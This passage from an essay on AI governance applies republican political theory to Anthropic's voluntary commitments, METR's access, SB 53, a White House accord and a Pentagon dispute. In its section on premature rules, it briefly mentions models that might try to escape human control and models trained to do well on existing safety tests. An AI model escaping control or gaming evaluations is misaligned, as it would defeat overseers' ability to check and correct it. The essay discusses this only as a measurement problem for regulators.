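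Amodei described several measures, including Anthropic's delay to its next training run, as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He hopes to "formalize" them over time.

Most of what Anthropic has done on its own makes its conduct more visible. The parts of Amodei's plan that would take decisions away from developers, such as speed limits and a government's power to block a model, mostly depend on a law. Waiting for a law makes sense if rivals would take over whatever a cautious company gave up. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which keeps its discretion until Congress acts, and that may take years.

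Anthropic could do a little more without waiting. For instance, it could sign a five-year contract that guarantees METR's access and requires Anthropic to pay a large sum if it ends the arrangement early. Competitors would gain little from this, and it would answer part of Gyges's objection.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of all kinds.) The companies' pledges included working with independent external auditors or evaluators.

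The Accord has deadlines, which the promises made to the Biden administration in 2023 mostly lacked. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who hopes to be rehired the next year also has some reason to be lenient.

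The Accord is voluntary, so no court can fine a company for ignoring it. The table shows the results of the five-question test for the Accord, SB 53 and METR's work at Anthropic.

| Question | SB 53 | METR at Anthropic | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can change it? | California's lawmakers can change the law, but each developer can change its own framework | Anthropic can end the access | Any company can withdraw |
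| Who outside must consent? | Nobody, for a change to a framework | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who judges compliance? | The attorney general and the courts | METR, on the matters it examines | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| Who can enforce it? | The attorney general | Nobody, though METR can publish criticism | Nobody, in law |
| Who can contest a change before it takes effect? | Nobody has a right to | METR may hear of it early and object | Nobody has a right to |

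A president has other ways to make a company keep its word. The federal government buys a great deal of software and controls the export of advanced chips, so a company that embarrassed the White House might lose contracts or face stricter export controls. This could make the Accord more effective than its legal status suggests. But the pressure would depend on the president's current priorities, and republican political theorists distrust that kind of discretionary power.

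### Could the state become the master?

Republican theorists have never thought that the state necessarily protects freedom. A government strong enough to control AI companies could also dominate them and everyone else.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how this might happen. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

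In this case officials used public power to punish a company for keeping a voluntary restraint. People who oppose autonomous weapons may have been glad that Anthropic could refuse. Others will say that an elected government should decide how to defend the country, and that a contractor with a veto over military policy is also a kind of master. Both groups can be right. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic had asked the public what limits it wanted. Congress could have set those limits by law but had left the two to settle the dispute themselves.

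Pettit's answer to the problem of state power is that citizens must be able to contest what the state does. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that officials must give reasons that people can dispute, that anyone affected must have a way to object, and that an impartial body must hear the objection. He doesn't require people to consent to every law, which would be impossible. *On the People's Terms* (2012) adds a rough test. Citizens who lose an argument with the government should be able to blame bad luck rather than a hostile will that controls them.

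Anthropic could contest the Pentagon's decision because it had money, lawyers and a judge to appeal to. Members of the public are in a weaker position. A developer can sue a regulator that is too strict, but the people put at risk when a regulator wrongly allows a dangerous model may have no right to sue anyone. Under SB 53, members of the public can't seek penalties themselves when the attorney general decides not to. So contestation as it works now is more likely to correct rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose, while Pettit's theory would require a remedy for both.

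Federal politicians might also remove the state laws. Newsom defended SB 53 as a model for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Anthropic then circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden some of those laws, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the bill would have let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

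In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the draft was stronger than the main bill before Congress in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. The requirement to go to court has some merit, since it would stop officials from banning a model out of spite. But "imminent" is a demanding standard for a danger that may give little warning, and a judge might refuse to act until it was too late.

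One national law could still be better than several state laws. Voters in Ohio have no say in what California demands of OpenAI, but they help elect Congress. The republican objection is to removing existing protections before anything as good replaces them. That objection is stronger when companies have helped write the law that will restrain them.

Foreigners have the least say, since they can't vote for Congress or for California's attorney general. Europeans are better off because the European Commission can fine an American company and keep its models off the European market. But a developer could leave that market and go on building the same models in the United States.

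### Are binding rules premature?

The best argument against strict laws today is that nobody knows enough to write them. Cotra thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature because auditors don't have an adequate standard to audit against. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. The companies' claims about safety are also too vague to prove or disprove.

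Companies' experience supports her. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, soon became too easy to be informative. If a legislature had written those tests into law, companies might still be running them every three months. Similarly, Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the risks from the weak models of that time.

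Cotra expects that the world will probably need shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and between countries, but she wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first. Her objection to setting binding rules before then would be less persuasive if dangerous models arrived before the research was done, and Amodei's forecast of 6–12 months leaves very little time for it.

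Lawmakers could also establish who has authority over changes to a framework before they know which changes are right. A law could require a developer to give a regulator 60 days' notice before weakening its framework, and allow the regulator to refuse. Lawmakers wouldn't have to agree on how to test for biological weapons, and the developer could still update its methods whenever it liked. If citizens could also challenge the regulator, this law would make the public more independent, in Pettit's sense, than requiring frameworks to cover many more topics would.

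The regulator would still have to judge mixed revisions, such as Anthropic's new threshold for biological weapons. To do that, officials would need the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A law could give them access, but if they had to keep the evidence secret, the public would be relying on their judgment much as it now relies on METR's.
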